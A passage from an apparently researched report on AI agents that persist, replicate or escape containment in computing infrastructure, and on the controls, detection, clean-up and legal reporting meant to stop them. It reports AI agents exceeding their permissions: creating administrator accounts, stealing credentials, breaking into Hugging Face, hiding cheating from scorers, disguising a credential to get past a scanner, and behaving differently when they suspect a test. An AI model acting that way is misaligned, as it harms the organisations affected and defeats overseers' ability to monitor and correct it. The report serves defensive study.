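| Zhang and colleagues | No | Partly, through a task on keeping a service running | Scored | Not scored | In the definition, but not scored separately |
| Siren | No | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

Persistence appears mainly in RepliBench and SOCK, where the agent is following instructions. No published test appears to score whether an agent uses a host's scheduler, pipeline or restart system without permission to keep itself running. A search of public sources could easily miss such a test, because AI companies do not publish all their tests and AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

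Current replication tests are weakest at covering what one agent leaves for another, although this accounts for almost everything that persisted in OpenAI's July incident. Test designers have a good reason for this gap, since they want each run to start from the same clean state. SOCK's tasks are independent and the model carries no memory from one to the next, which makes results easier to compare but prevents the model from inheriting anything from an earlier task.

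### Ability tests that revealed inclination

Agents sometimes do things in an ability test that nobody planned to measure. In a cybersecurity challenge, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

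In another AISI cyber evaluation, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service, trying to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI reports that this set off a security alert and did no damage. The code ran on a computer AISI didn't control, so stopping the test would not necessarily have stopped the code.

These cases are useful because the agents were working on a hard task and had a real incentive to behave this way. They are poor evidence of how often the behaviour occurs, because an evaluator who hadn't planned to measure it may not have recorded it consistently, and a task about breaking into computers probably encourages it more than ordinary office work would.

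### Models that recognise a test

A reassuring result on inclination means less if the model knew it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, in which case the result reveals little about how it behaves outside tests.

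A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. To find cases where it did act, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was treating a situation as a test, then judged whether this had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found such a link in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

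A model may behave better than it would at work if it suspects a test of its good conduct, but worse if it thinks it is attacking a simulation where nobody can come to harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems after being told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access.

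Recognition matters less in a test like Palisade's, where the prompt openly asks for the behaviour, but a model could still fail on purpose. AISI's trends report found that some models could underperform when a prompt told them to, but it had not detected any doing so intentionally during testing runs. A high score on SOCK or in the Palisade study is therefore good evidence that a model has the ability, while a low score is somewhat weaker evidence that it doesn't.

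### Why a few hundred clean runs prove little

If an evaluator runs an agent 300 times and never sees it set up an unauthorised job, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1%, assuming the runs are independent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no unauthorised jobs in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The true rate may well be far lower, or zero. But a large company could quickly reach a million runs, and a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 of them included an unauthorised job.

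As a rule of thumb, when no failures occur in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs. The rule is too rough for very few runs. For ten clean runs, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%, so Claude Sonnet 4's overuse rate of zero on the managed cluster is compatible with overuse in a quarter of all runs. SOCK appears to have run each model only once on each task, which is too few to estimate how often rare failures occur.

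Some known misbehaviour is too rare to show up reliably in a few hundred runs. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it found certain unwanted behaviours in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 300 outputs would have about a 3% chance of including at least one example.

Persistence makes rare events more important. If an agent creates one unauthorised job in 10,000 runs, that job may start every night until someone finds it, whereas one rude answer in 10,000 happens only once.

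The calculation also assumes that one run doesn't affect another, but OpenAI's busiest message board grew from one agent's request for help. A test that properly isolates its agents can't show this kind of influence, so even 30,000 clean runs would be a poor guide to how agents behave when they share a package store.

### What evaluators record

Most published results report only whether the agent completed the task. SOCK also uses a separate monitor to record file locations and the identifiers of running processes. Zhang and colleagues track the number and status of copies on the cluster. Neither describes a full list of the accounts, permissions and scheduled jobs that remain after a task, although agents at OpenAI created accounts that remained after their runs ended.

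AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the Mythos 5 incident. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Real-time monitoring should help an evaluator see an agent create something, but it doesn't by itself show what is still there later.

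The other approach is to review old records, and it depends on having all of them. Anthropic found only three of its four incidents in its first search because it had overlooked a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. It found them in August while collecting material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

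A search on that scale can find events that an evaluation of a few hundred runs would miss. But Anthropic's first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it could have overlooked an agent that scheduled a job on its own machine. Transcripts also normally end when the agent stops, so they may not show what a program it left behind does later.

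## Which controls limit what an agent can set running?

Even if a company can't tell from tests whether an agent would set itself up to run again, it can still limit what the agent is able to start. Engineers developed most of the controls for this before AI agents existed, to protect software releases from careless colleagues and stolen passwords.

Two US documents cover software pipelines in general. *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), from NSA and CISA, advises organisations that run them. *Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (2024), from NIST, the US standards institute, covers software security from source code to release. The main official guidance written for agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United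 States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

NIST is preparing more detailed American guidance, with lists of controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October 2026, still describes both as proposed. Defenders therefore rely partly on rules that assume a human developer, and some of those rules fit agents badly.

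### Least privilege and credentials that expire

Least privilege can limit an agent's use of automation directly, because the system checks whether a program's identity has permission for the action it is attempting. An agent without permission to create scheduled jobs, for example, can't leave one behind. NSA and CISA also recommend separating duties, because developers who submit code don't need to change the build environment, and engineers who maintain builds don't need to edit the source code.

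ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that each agent have its own identity, that no agent be able to change its own permissions, and that systems refuse any agent or key missing from a register of approved ones. The register limits spread because a new instance without an entry gets no access. It doesn't help if the new instance uses the original agent's key, because the two then look the same.

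The agencies also want credentials to expire when the job is done. An agent that finds an expired token in a shared store can't use it. The access tokens that OpenAI's package service gave agents in July lasted a year.

Short-lived credentials don't stop a scheduled job from running again, though. The job legitimately receives a new credential each time it starts, so it can run every night for years even if each credential expires after an hour. Short-lived credentials also offer little protection against anyone who holds the key used to issue them, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July.

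Narrow permissions slow an agent down because it has to stop more often to ask for access, and the people answering are tempted to grant too much. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Its employer reviewed that access only once, at the start. Someone who gains control of a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments.

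### A second person for pipelines and infrastructure

NSA and CISA advise that no developer should be able to add code until another developer has reviewed and approved it. One stolen account is then much less likely to be enough to add code. NIST adds that people who can approve changes can't approve their own.

NIST also recommends that engineers make every change in the files that declare the infrastructure, never directly on a running system. A tool regularly compares the running system with the files, then either restores the declared state or alerts someone to the difference. To make a change last, an agent has to get it into the files, which requires a second person's approval. Recreating systems from the files can restore an intruder's foothold, but it helps the defender as long as the second person checks changes carefully before approving them.

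When changes require two people, agents make it less obvious who the second person is. If an employee's agent writes a change under its own identity and the employee approves it, the system records two parties, but only one human has looked at the change, and that person may be in a hurry for the result. An organization whose rule was written for two developers needs to specify whether an agent counts as one of them.

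Approval also fails when a change can bypass it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack in June 2026 that began with a Red Hat employee's compromised account. The attacker's changes skipped code review and led to malicious versions of at least 32 packages, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week.

Some pipelines run a proposed change before anyone approves it, as Hugging Face's did in July. NIST suggests either running such changes in a sandbox without network access or secrets, or holding changes from outside contributors until a maintainer agrees to run them. The sandbox would have blocked the signal that the agents' code sent from Hugging Face. The rule for outside contributors might not have applied, because the agents were using a key from inside the company.

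Reviewers' time is the main expense, and it grows with the number of proposals. An agent can write proposals all night.

### Automatic policy checks

A policy check is a program that compares a proposed change with written rules and blocks any change that breaks them. It takes seconds, so it suits agents that propose many changes. In NIST's examples for software releases, a pipeline might reject a program that didn't come from the approved build process or that lacks a recent scan for security weaknesses. For infrastructure, an organisation might require every scheduled job to have a named owner and an end date, which prevents jobs from running on unnoticed after whoever created them is gone.

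Rules are useful where an agent has a plausible reason to do the wrong thing. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. It might turn off security updates because they require restarts. A rule against turning off updates blocks this, whatever the agent's reasoning.

A rule covers only what its author anticipated. For example, a limit on new machines doesn't cover an extra task on an existing machine. Also, if a system checks permissions only when a program starts, the program can keep using an approval that is no longer valid, so the agencies recommend checking at each request.

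Someone has to maintain the rules, and rules that are too strict block legitimate work. NIST warns that code-checking tools with too many false positives cause alert fatigue, in which developers stop taking the warnings seriously. The agencies suggest having a second agent compare new tasks with policy. This agent could handle cases that no rule covers, but it could also make the same mistake as the first, particularly if both use the same model.

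### Signed and traceable software

Systems that reuse stored copies of software need to check that each copy is the right one. A digital signature shows who signed the software and whether it has changed since. Provenance records which system built the software, from what source code and by what process.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard that grades how much a user can trust this record. The table summarises the levels in SLSA's *Build* track.

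| Level | What the record offers | What it prevents | What it takes to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A description of how the software was built, which is trivial to forge | Honest mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong source | Little change to existing work |
| 2 | A signature from a hosted build service | Alterations after the build | Moving builds to such a service |
| 3 | A signature from a service that keeps builds apart and its signing keys out of their reach | Alterations during the build | Usually significant changes to the build service |

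A signature lets a machine check a program before running it, without relying on every system the program has passed through. A system that required a signature from the approved build service would probably have refused the image that OpenAI's agents substituted in July. In theory, a company could instead set permissions so that only the official pipeline can release anything, but SLSA's maintainers argue that such settings are "almost impossible to get right and keep right", partly because people nearly always end up with access they shouldn't have.

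Checking provenance does not stop malicious code released through a project's own pipeline. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), on 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites, and their worm then reached more than 170 packages. The TanStack files had valid signatures, and their provenance correctly named the project and its release pipeline, because the attackers' code had run inside that pipeline. A user who checked that the software came from the expected builder would have accepted it.

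Some reports said these packages had met level 3. SLSA's maintainers reply that the build service had not, because one build could influence another and reach the means of signing. They say a true level 3 service would have prevented this particular attack. Even level 3 shows only that the service faithfully turned the source code into a program, so it would still build and sign harmful source code. Unit 42 notes that the Red Hat packages in June also had valid provenance.

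Signing protects well against an agent that can write to a package store but can't change the source code. If the agent has permission to change the code, the pipeline signs the agent's changes as it would anyone else's. SLSA now has a separate track for source code, which records whether a change went through the required review, so a policy check can require evidence of both the review and the build. Each SLSA build level covers only one build, so a program with a high level can still contain a carelessly built component.

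### Limits on spending and capacity

A quota caps how many machines a program can use, how much money it can spend or how many requests it can make. It doesn't depend on anyone judging whether the program is legitimate, so it is a useful backstop when other controls wrongly allow a program. It mainly limits autoscaling and the number of instances. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks.

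For an agent that doesn't carry its own weights, a quota is most useful on the key it uses to call the model, because every step requires a request. If a key allows 1,000 requests an hour and each instance needs 100, ten instances reach the limit, and adding an eleventh doesn't increase the total work they can do.

One cheap agent can easily stay below a spending limit. GitHub's test-writing agent cost less than $2 a day, and a budget that lets a team use agents can probably cover another like it. A daily quota also doesn't limit how many days an agent can run.

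Quotas are a hindrance in an emergency. NSA and CISA want pipelines to be able to expand quickly, as many had to when organisations rushed to replace software affected by Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used component. A low limit is a reasonable compromise if a person can raise it but the agent can't.

### Expiry dates on workloads

An expiry date stops a job that nobody renews, which would otherwise keep running until someone remembered to stop it.

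Official guidance includes several kinds of time limit. NSA and CISA say that temporary machines must not outlast the pipeline run that needed them. ASD's ACSC and its partners want an expiry timer, and a record of who granted what, whenever an agent delegates authority. NIST suggests a "build horizon", a maximum age for software that a system will launch.

An expiry date has to apply to the declaration that a copy should be running, as well as to the running copy itself. Otherwise, a control program will replace the copy after it expires.

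Expiry is valuable because it works even when nobody suspects a problem. A 30-day limit would still end a rogue deployment too small to attract attention.

An expiry date has no effect if the system renews jobs automatically or an agent can renew its own. A build horizon has a similar flaw, since a pipeline that rebuilds everything each night also gives an unwanted program a recent build date. Ending a job also doesn't remove the accounts it created or the notes it left on somebody else's website.

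Legitimate jobs expire too, so the housing association's list of overdue rents would stop arriving one month, and the manager might not notice for some time. After this happens a few times, staff may start renewing every job without checking it.

### Isolation, and what OpenAI changed

Isolation controls which systems can reach one another. A shared service can undermine it, as OpenAI's package service did in July.

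On 20 July, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing network traffic from the sandboxes and required each to run inside a small virtual machine, which separates a program from its host more strongly than an ordinary container does. It also prevented the creation of entry points from the internet and eventually removed the package service from that environment.

OpenAI's longer-term design allows for some part of it failing. High-risk workloads can't reach the internet directly or through another service, though some may use a cache of web material for specific tasks. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster have independent network controls. OpenAI has added technical controls meant to stop workloads, and services that an agent has compromised, from changing their own network boundaries. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services.

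OpenAI also plans to test these barriers regularly with its own models, because several unrelated changes over a few days can open a gap that none of the people making them would notice. The incident, in which agents got through several controls, supports the company's conclusion that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

These measures make research slower, though OpenAI doesn't say by how much. They could also increase the pressure that led to the incident, because stricter isolation will accidentally make more tasks impossible. Isolation therefore works best with an agent that can report that it is stuck and stop.

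### OpenAI's tests of its own safeguards

The agents in July ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, because the evaluation was meant to measure what the models could do. Afterwards, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the incident. The test compared simple, generic instructions with OpenAI's production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user's request).

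In preliminary experiments, the production version could reduce these attempts to less than 1% of their original rate. OpenAI attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage of its report and to the Codex harness in another, so it isn't clear which product the figure applies to.

A hundredfold reduction is large but doesn't prevent every case. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the reduction applied directly to them, which is a crude assumption, about seven would still have joined.

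OpenAI also replayed some of the July runs through its automatic review system, in which a second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions before they happen. This reviewer either blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. In normal use, though, an action that needs no extra permission, such as posting the first note on the message board, might never reach the reviewer.

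In these tests, OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards on an incident whose details it already knew. It doesn't report the number of runs behind either result or how often the reviewer would have interrupted harmless work. The direction of the effect is believable, since clearer instructions also helped in Anthropic's Siren tests, but someone outside OpenAI needs to confirm the size.

These safeguards also cannot replace isolation in the setting where the incident happened. Evaluators who want to measure a model's full capabilities will keep switching its safeguards off, leaving only the barriers around the model.

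### One proposal, four layers

Suppose a regional bus company lets an agent look after its journey-planning website. The agent can propose changes to the infrastructure files but can't apply them. Before the new school term, it proposes increasing the number of web servers from six to ten for two weeks. It also proposes a sensible addition that nobody asked for, a nightly job that would start an agent to check whether the extra servers are still needed.

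An engineer who didn't assign the agent's task reads the proposal first. She is happy with the servers but asks about the nightly job, and agrees to be its owner once she understands it. Then the policy check confirms that everything in the proposal has an owner and an end date, and that the job can read the website's traffic figures but can't change anything. The proposal is within the company's quota for the project, which is twelve servers and $20 a day in model fees. After 14 days, the system removes the extra servers and the job from the files unless the engineer renews them.

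Each layer has gaps, and the table shows what the others would still limit.

| Layer that fails | How it might fail | What still limits the result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The engineer is tired and doesn't notice the nightly job | The job can only read traffic figures, costs at most $20 a day and ends after 14 days |
| Policy check | A missing rule lets the job have permission to change servers | The engineer may notice the permission, the project can't exceed twelve servers, and the job ends after 14 days |
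| Capacity limit | Someone raised it to 1,000 servers in an emergency and forgot to lower it | The engineer approved ten servers, the job can't add any, and the extra ones disappear after 14 days |
| Expiry | The date covers the servers but not the job | The job returns every night, but it can only read figures, stays within the budget and has an owner to ask about it |

The last failure could cost the company up to $7,300 in a year, but the job still couldn't alter anything. The other layers only limit what the job does, so without a working expiry date it can keep running.

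This protection depends on the layers failing for different reasons. Suppose the engineer misses one bad proposal in ten and the policy check misses one in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, one bad proposal in fifty gets past both (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). If both rely on the agent's summary of its change, a misleading summary can get a bad proposal past both, and as many as one in ten could get through. Both therefore need to examine the change itself.

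All four layers fail at once if the agent can edit the rules, the quota, the expiry dates and the list of approvers. Many companies also keep these as files in a repository, so the bus company should store them somewhere the agent can't propose changes, or at least require different people to approve changes to them.

### Does approval cancel out the benefit of autonomy?

Requiring human approval uses up some of the time that agents save. If an agent proposes 60 changes a day and each takes five minutes to review, an engineer spends five hours a day reviewing them. The engineer will either become the bottleneck or stop reading the changes properly, and then approval no longer works as a control.

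The usual reply is that permissions can vary with the stakes. If 50 of those 60 changes are minor and need only a policy check, reviewing the other 10 takes 50 minutes. ASD's ACSC and its partners propose that several agents must agree on actions with moderate stakes, and that a person must also approve those with high stakes. They want human approval for actions such as resetting systems, opening outgoing network connections and deleting critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide what needs approval.

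Permissions can also widen over time. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* summarises advice from July that agents used in cyber defence should gain autonomy only as confidence in them grows. ASD (2026) also recommends having a way to interrupt or halt agents where necessary.

The reply is mostly right, but the middle of the scale is weak. Agents that share a model are likely to miss the same problems, and in July OpenAI's agents readily helped one another with unauthorised work. Agreement between three such agents may be little more reliable than the judgment of one.

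It is also hard to rank actions by their stakes. The agencies suggest judging an action by its likely impact, its probability and how easily someone could reverse it. The bus company's nightly job would rank near the bottom because it uses few resources, reads a few figures and is quick to delete, even though it is the only part of the proposal that starts an agent again without anyone asking. A scale meant to limit persistence has to give extra weight to anything that will run by itself later.

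The agencies are stricter than the reply suggests. They advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material, and putting containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. Many companies, including those that let agents write most of their code, have already gone well beyond that. These companies have to choose what their reviewers check in the limited time they have. Recurring jobs are a good choice because five minutes reviewing a job that runs every night for a year comes to less than a second per run.

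## How would defenders notice it, and how would they know it was gone?

Reviewers and policy checks will let some bad changes through, and defenders then have to notice the result. That is hard when the result is a scheduled job or a new container, because a company's own systems create those all day.

### Why legitimate tools are hard to watch

Virus scanners and similar products mostly look for known signs of an intrusion, such as a particular malicious file. An intruder who lives off the land leaves few of these. CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), written with agencies from five countries, explains that the tools such an intruder uses often carry valid digital signatures, so defenders may assume they are safe no matter who runs them. CISA's red teams, which test organisations by attacking them with permission, often work this way, and defenders rarely detect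 them.

Automation also makes detection harder, because backup programs and security scanners do things that would look alarming if a person did them, such as reading every file on a server at three in the morning. CISA warns that such systems can "drown analysts in log events" unless someone has categorized their activity.

The guidance recommends keeping a baseline, a record of what normally happens. Automated tools should be the easiest to describe, since each has usual hours, machines and accounts. If a dental practice's backup normally runs at two o'clock, a run at noon stands out. An AI agent's work is less regular. It might read ten files on Monday and 4,000 on Tuesday because someone gave it a bigger task, and a baseline loose enough to allow for that would also miss a lot of misbehaviour. The agent's schedule, account and key vary much less than its work, so they make a better baseline.

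The security staff who watch for intruders often don't know what is normal. CISA found that they commonly work apart from the IT teams, who could say at once whether an automated job was theirs. In large organisations an investigation may take several months, and the intruder can use that time to gain more access.

### One real alert in 1,100

Suppose a company's automation makes 10,000 changes a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, which means one harmful change every ten days. A detector catches 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day:

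- real alerts: 10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.09
- false alarms: 9,999.9 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- share of alerts that are real: 0.09 ÷ 100.09 ≈ 1 in 1,100

Staff would see about 100 alerts a day, with a real one every 11 days. Checking them at ten minutes each would take nearly 17 hours a day. Someone who has just dismissed several hundred false alarms may well dismiss the next alert too.

Catching more of the harmful changes barely raises the share of alerts that are real. If a detector caught all of them, still only one alert in 1,000 would be real. Cutting the false alarms to a tenth instead would raise the share to about one in 110.

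Tracing each workload to an owner and an approved change can work even better. Suppose a program matches 9,900 of the day's changes to a named owner and an approval, leaving 100 unmatched. If the harmful changes are always among those 100, the same detector raises about one false alarm a day, and one alert in 12 is real. Unmatched changes are probably odder than average, so the detector might flag 10% of them instead of 1%. Even then, about one alert in 110 would be real, and defenders would have ten alerts a day to check instead of 100.

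The search is weak where it assumes that harmful changes have no approval. If a tired engineer approves a harmful job, or an agent acts under its user's account, the change matches the records and the search misses it. If this happens with half of the harmful changes, the company catches 45% instead of 90%. It would be sensible to spend some of the saved time checking approved changes at random.

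Defenders can plant decoys, such as a fake password left in a file. No legitimate program has a reason to use the password, so an alert about it is probably real. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems.

### What each kind of record can reveal

An inventory lists the software, accounts and scheduled jobs that exist now. CISA notes that regular inventories can catch activity that logs missed, either because the logs recorded the wrong events or because the activity happened before anyone improved them. Inventories are useful for finding persistence because a job that has to last will still be there at the next inventory. An agent that starts and finishes between two inventories won't appear, though anything it left behind might.

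Comparing the declared systems with the actual ones reveals machines or permissions that nobody declared. CISA recommends keeping backups of infrastructure as code for this purpose. The comparison won't reveal an unwanted job that someone has added to the declaration, because the declared and actual systems then match. Defenders also need to compare the current declaration with an older copy and ask who approved each difference.

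The control plane is the part of a cloud service that creates machines, accounts and permissions on request. Its logs, together with identity logs, can show which account created a new administrator and when. They are probably the best place to see an agent spread, because starting another cloud machine requires a request to the control plane. CISA advises companies to log even the cloud services and regions they don't use, since an intruder may choose them for that reason, and to keep the logs in a separate place where intruders can't alter them. Control plane and identity logs would not normally show an agent writing a note in a file that it already had permission to edit.

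Defenders can find an agent through its spending, because every request to a model costs money. An agent that costs $2 a day adds about $60 a month. Nobody would notice that in a $60,000 bill, but it would be obvious on the bill for an API key that the company thought was unused. Small agents are therefore easier to find when each job has its own key. A password that one agent has left for another won't show up on a bill, because it costs nothing until someone uses it.

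### OpenAI's alerts

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the activity that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team saw that an agent was using the message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research environment was checking which network services would respond. Responders traced this to the ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had obtained administrator access the day before, but responders did not discover this until 5 July.

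The tool worked on 27 June, and the investigation led to the right evaluation, but the decision that followed was wrong. The evaluation asked agents to break into programs, so strange network activity may have looked like part of the exercise.

The alert on 5 July, after the outage, led responders to take the package service offline, save its storage and revoke the agents' credentials the same day. But the people leading the response still missed the importance of the message board, which responders had come across eight days earlier. Agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

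OpenAI does not describe any alert that led it to intervene while its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool correctly flagged unusual requests concerning identities in the package service. Staff acted on the alert that day, but they didn't begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and created another administrator account.

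OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up and had seen the name of OpenAI's package service in its investigation. Neither company's records alone had been enough to identify the cause.

### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitors it now uses would have detected the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Before the incident, it had used such monitors mainly on agents that helped staff with coding, and much less on research workloads.

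OpenAI now also expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the 27 June run, because the responders had found real misuse of the package service.

The estimate is plausible because the July agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI found that some tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer by tampering with their own outputs and message logs. These agents described the tampering explicitly in their reasoning, and none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors read.

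The long-running model that OpenAI paused had disguised a credential after a scanner blocked it from using it, and wrote that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI had its new monitor follow whole sessions because each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI knew what to look for when it made its estimate, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The 30-minute rule is practical only if severe alerts are rare. Checking 100 a day could take up to 50 hours of staff time daily. The method also depends on readable reasoning, and insiders have told Axios that the newest models sometimes hide their reasoning.

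The replay test on the paused model has similar limits. The new safeguards missed only actions that OpenAI itself judged to be low-severity, but OpenAI replayed only a small set of situations and published no counts. The comparison is also rough, because the model's choices are partly random and OpenAI could not recreate each situation exactly, so the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour.

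One of the misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to end. It timed out before running, so the low rating may be partly due to luck. On a more responsive machine, the same command could have stopped much of someone's work.

OpenAI made the first version of these safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt less often. This makes them easier to use, but they may also miss more. Only published figures for both false alarms and missed detections would show how good the tradeoff is.

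### Removing all of it

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods (groups of containers that run together) that agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories (storage areas) in the package service that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. Only the six pods, less than 2% of these 339 items, were running programs, so responders who looked only for running agents would have left the repositories and accounts in place.

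OpenAI disabled the repositories instead of deleting them, reinstalled the machines it knew agents had broken into, and began rebuilding the cluster, the database and the storage.

Complete removal has six parts, and skipping any of them can undo the others.

| Step | What can happen if defenders skip it |
|---|---|
| Stop the running instances | An agent that is still running recreates what defenders delete |
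| Remove the definitions that recreate them | A scheduler or control program starts them again |
| Replace the credentials | Someone with an old key logs back in |
| Clear the stored copies | A restart fetches the altered software, or a later agent finds the notes |
| Rebuild from trusted sources | Changes that nobody discovered stay on the old machines |
| Revoke access to the model | Any scaffold that defenders missed can resume work |

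The order matters too, because if defenders replace a password while an unwanted program can still read where it is stored, the program gets the new one. Old credentials can also keep working after a single reset. CISA says that one central account in Windows networks stores two passwords, so defenders have to reset it twice and let the first reset reach every server before starting the second.

CISA advises finding the most powerful account the intruder reached, then resetting every account within its reach. For network devices, defenders should check both the settings now in use and the stored settings the device will load when it next starts, because an intruder may have changed only one set.

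On 19 July, agents used a stolen signing key to become administrators again. They could do this because OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft and so had not replaced the key or cleared the copy left in the package service.

Defenders can trust a rebuild source only if it predates the intrusion, and they often don't know when the intrusion began. OpenAI's earliest known case of an agent writing an arbitrary file to the package service dates from 20 April, 11 weeks before the first rebuild. Restoring a backup from June could also have restored the agents' messages.

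Some copies may be on systems that the defender doesn't own. OpenAI's agents stored stolen credentials and other files in an account at another storage company, and OpenAI had to arrange to preserve and then remove the public files.

Even revoking access to the model can be difficult. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down and its weights locked away. On 29 July, six days later, OpenAI found and shut down one more version, which had been getting little traffic. The search took this long even though the company owned the model, the servers and the records, and was looking hard.

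### Checking that nothing is left

If an unwanted job runs once a month, a week without activity is weak evidence that it is gone. Defenders have to wait for at least one full cycle of the longest schedule they use. They can also restart systems on purpose to see whether a control program recreates something from a definition they missed. After the restart, they can repeat the inventory and compare it with the declared systems again.

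If a forgotten job still launches a scaffold that uses a cancelled key, the model provider will refuse its requests, and the refusals can show which machine the requests came from. A company that cancels a key should therefore ask the provider to watch for further attempts to use it. CISA similarly recommends watching related accounts after a reset and reviewing connections that a firewall has blocked.

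These checks can't prove that nothing remains, and they don't show whether new agents would do the same thing again, as happened with the message board in July. Before allowing agents back, defenders need some reason to think that the next ones will behave differently or be unable to use the same route.

### Who has to be told in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. The code's drafters assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Under the code's safety part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers report to the Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

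A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The time runs from when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

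The Hugging Face break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. The main model was for internal research, but that probably doesn't exempt it, because the code covers a model's whole life and the EU AI Act's *Recital 115* refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use". GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, was also involved. But the Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

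An agent that only keeps itself running is harder to classify. The code counts a model's theft of its own weights as a serious breach, which it defines as access to or transfer of the weights "or associated assets" from secure storage. An agent that sends ordinary requests to an inference server doesn't access or transfer either, unless a regulator reads "associated assets" very broadly. An unauthorised job that harmed nobody would probably be a near miss, which a developer reports only as background to a serious incident. The Act's definitions also take precedence over the code's, so it is debatable whether a breach without wider harm counts.

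### Who has to be told in California

*California SB 53* (2025) gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The law's threshold is high. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

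| Event | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sets up an unapproved nightly job, deceives nobody and does no harm | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| An agent deceives its developer's monitors to stay running | Reportable if it amounts to a serious breach | Reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
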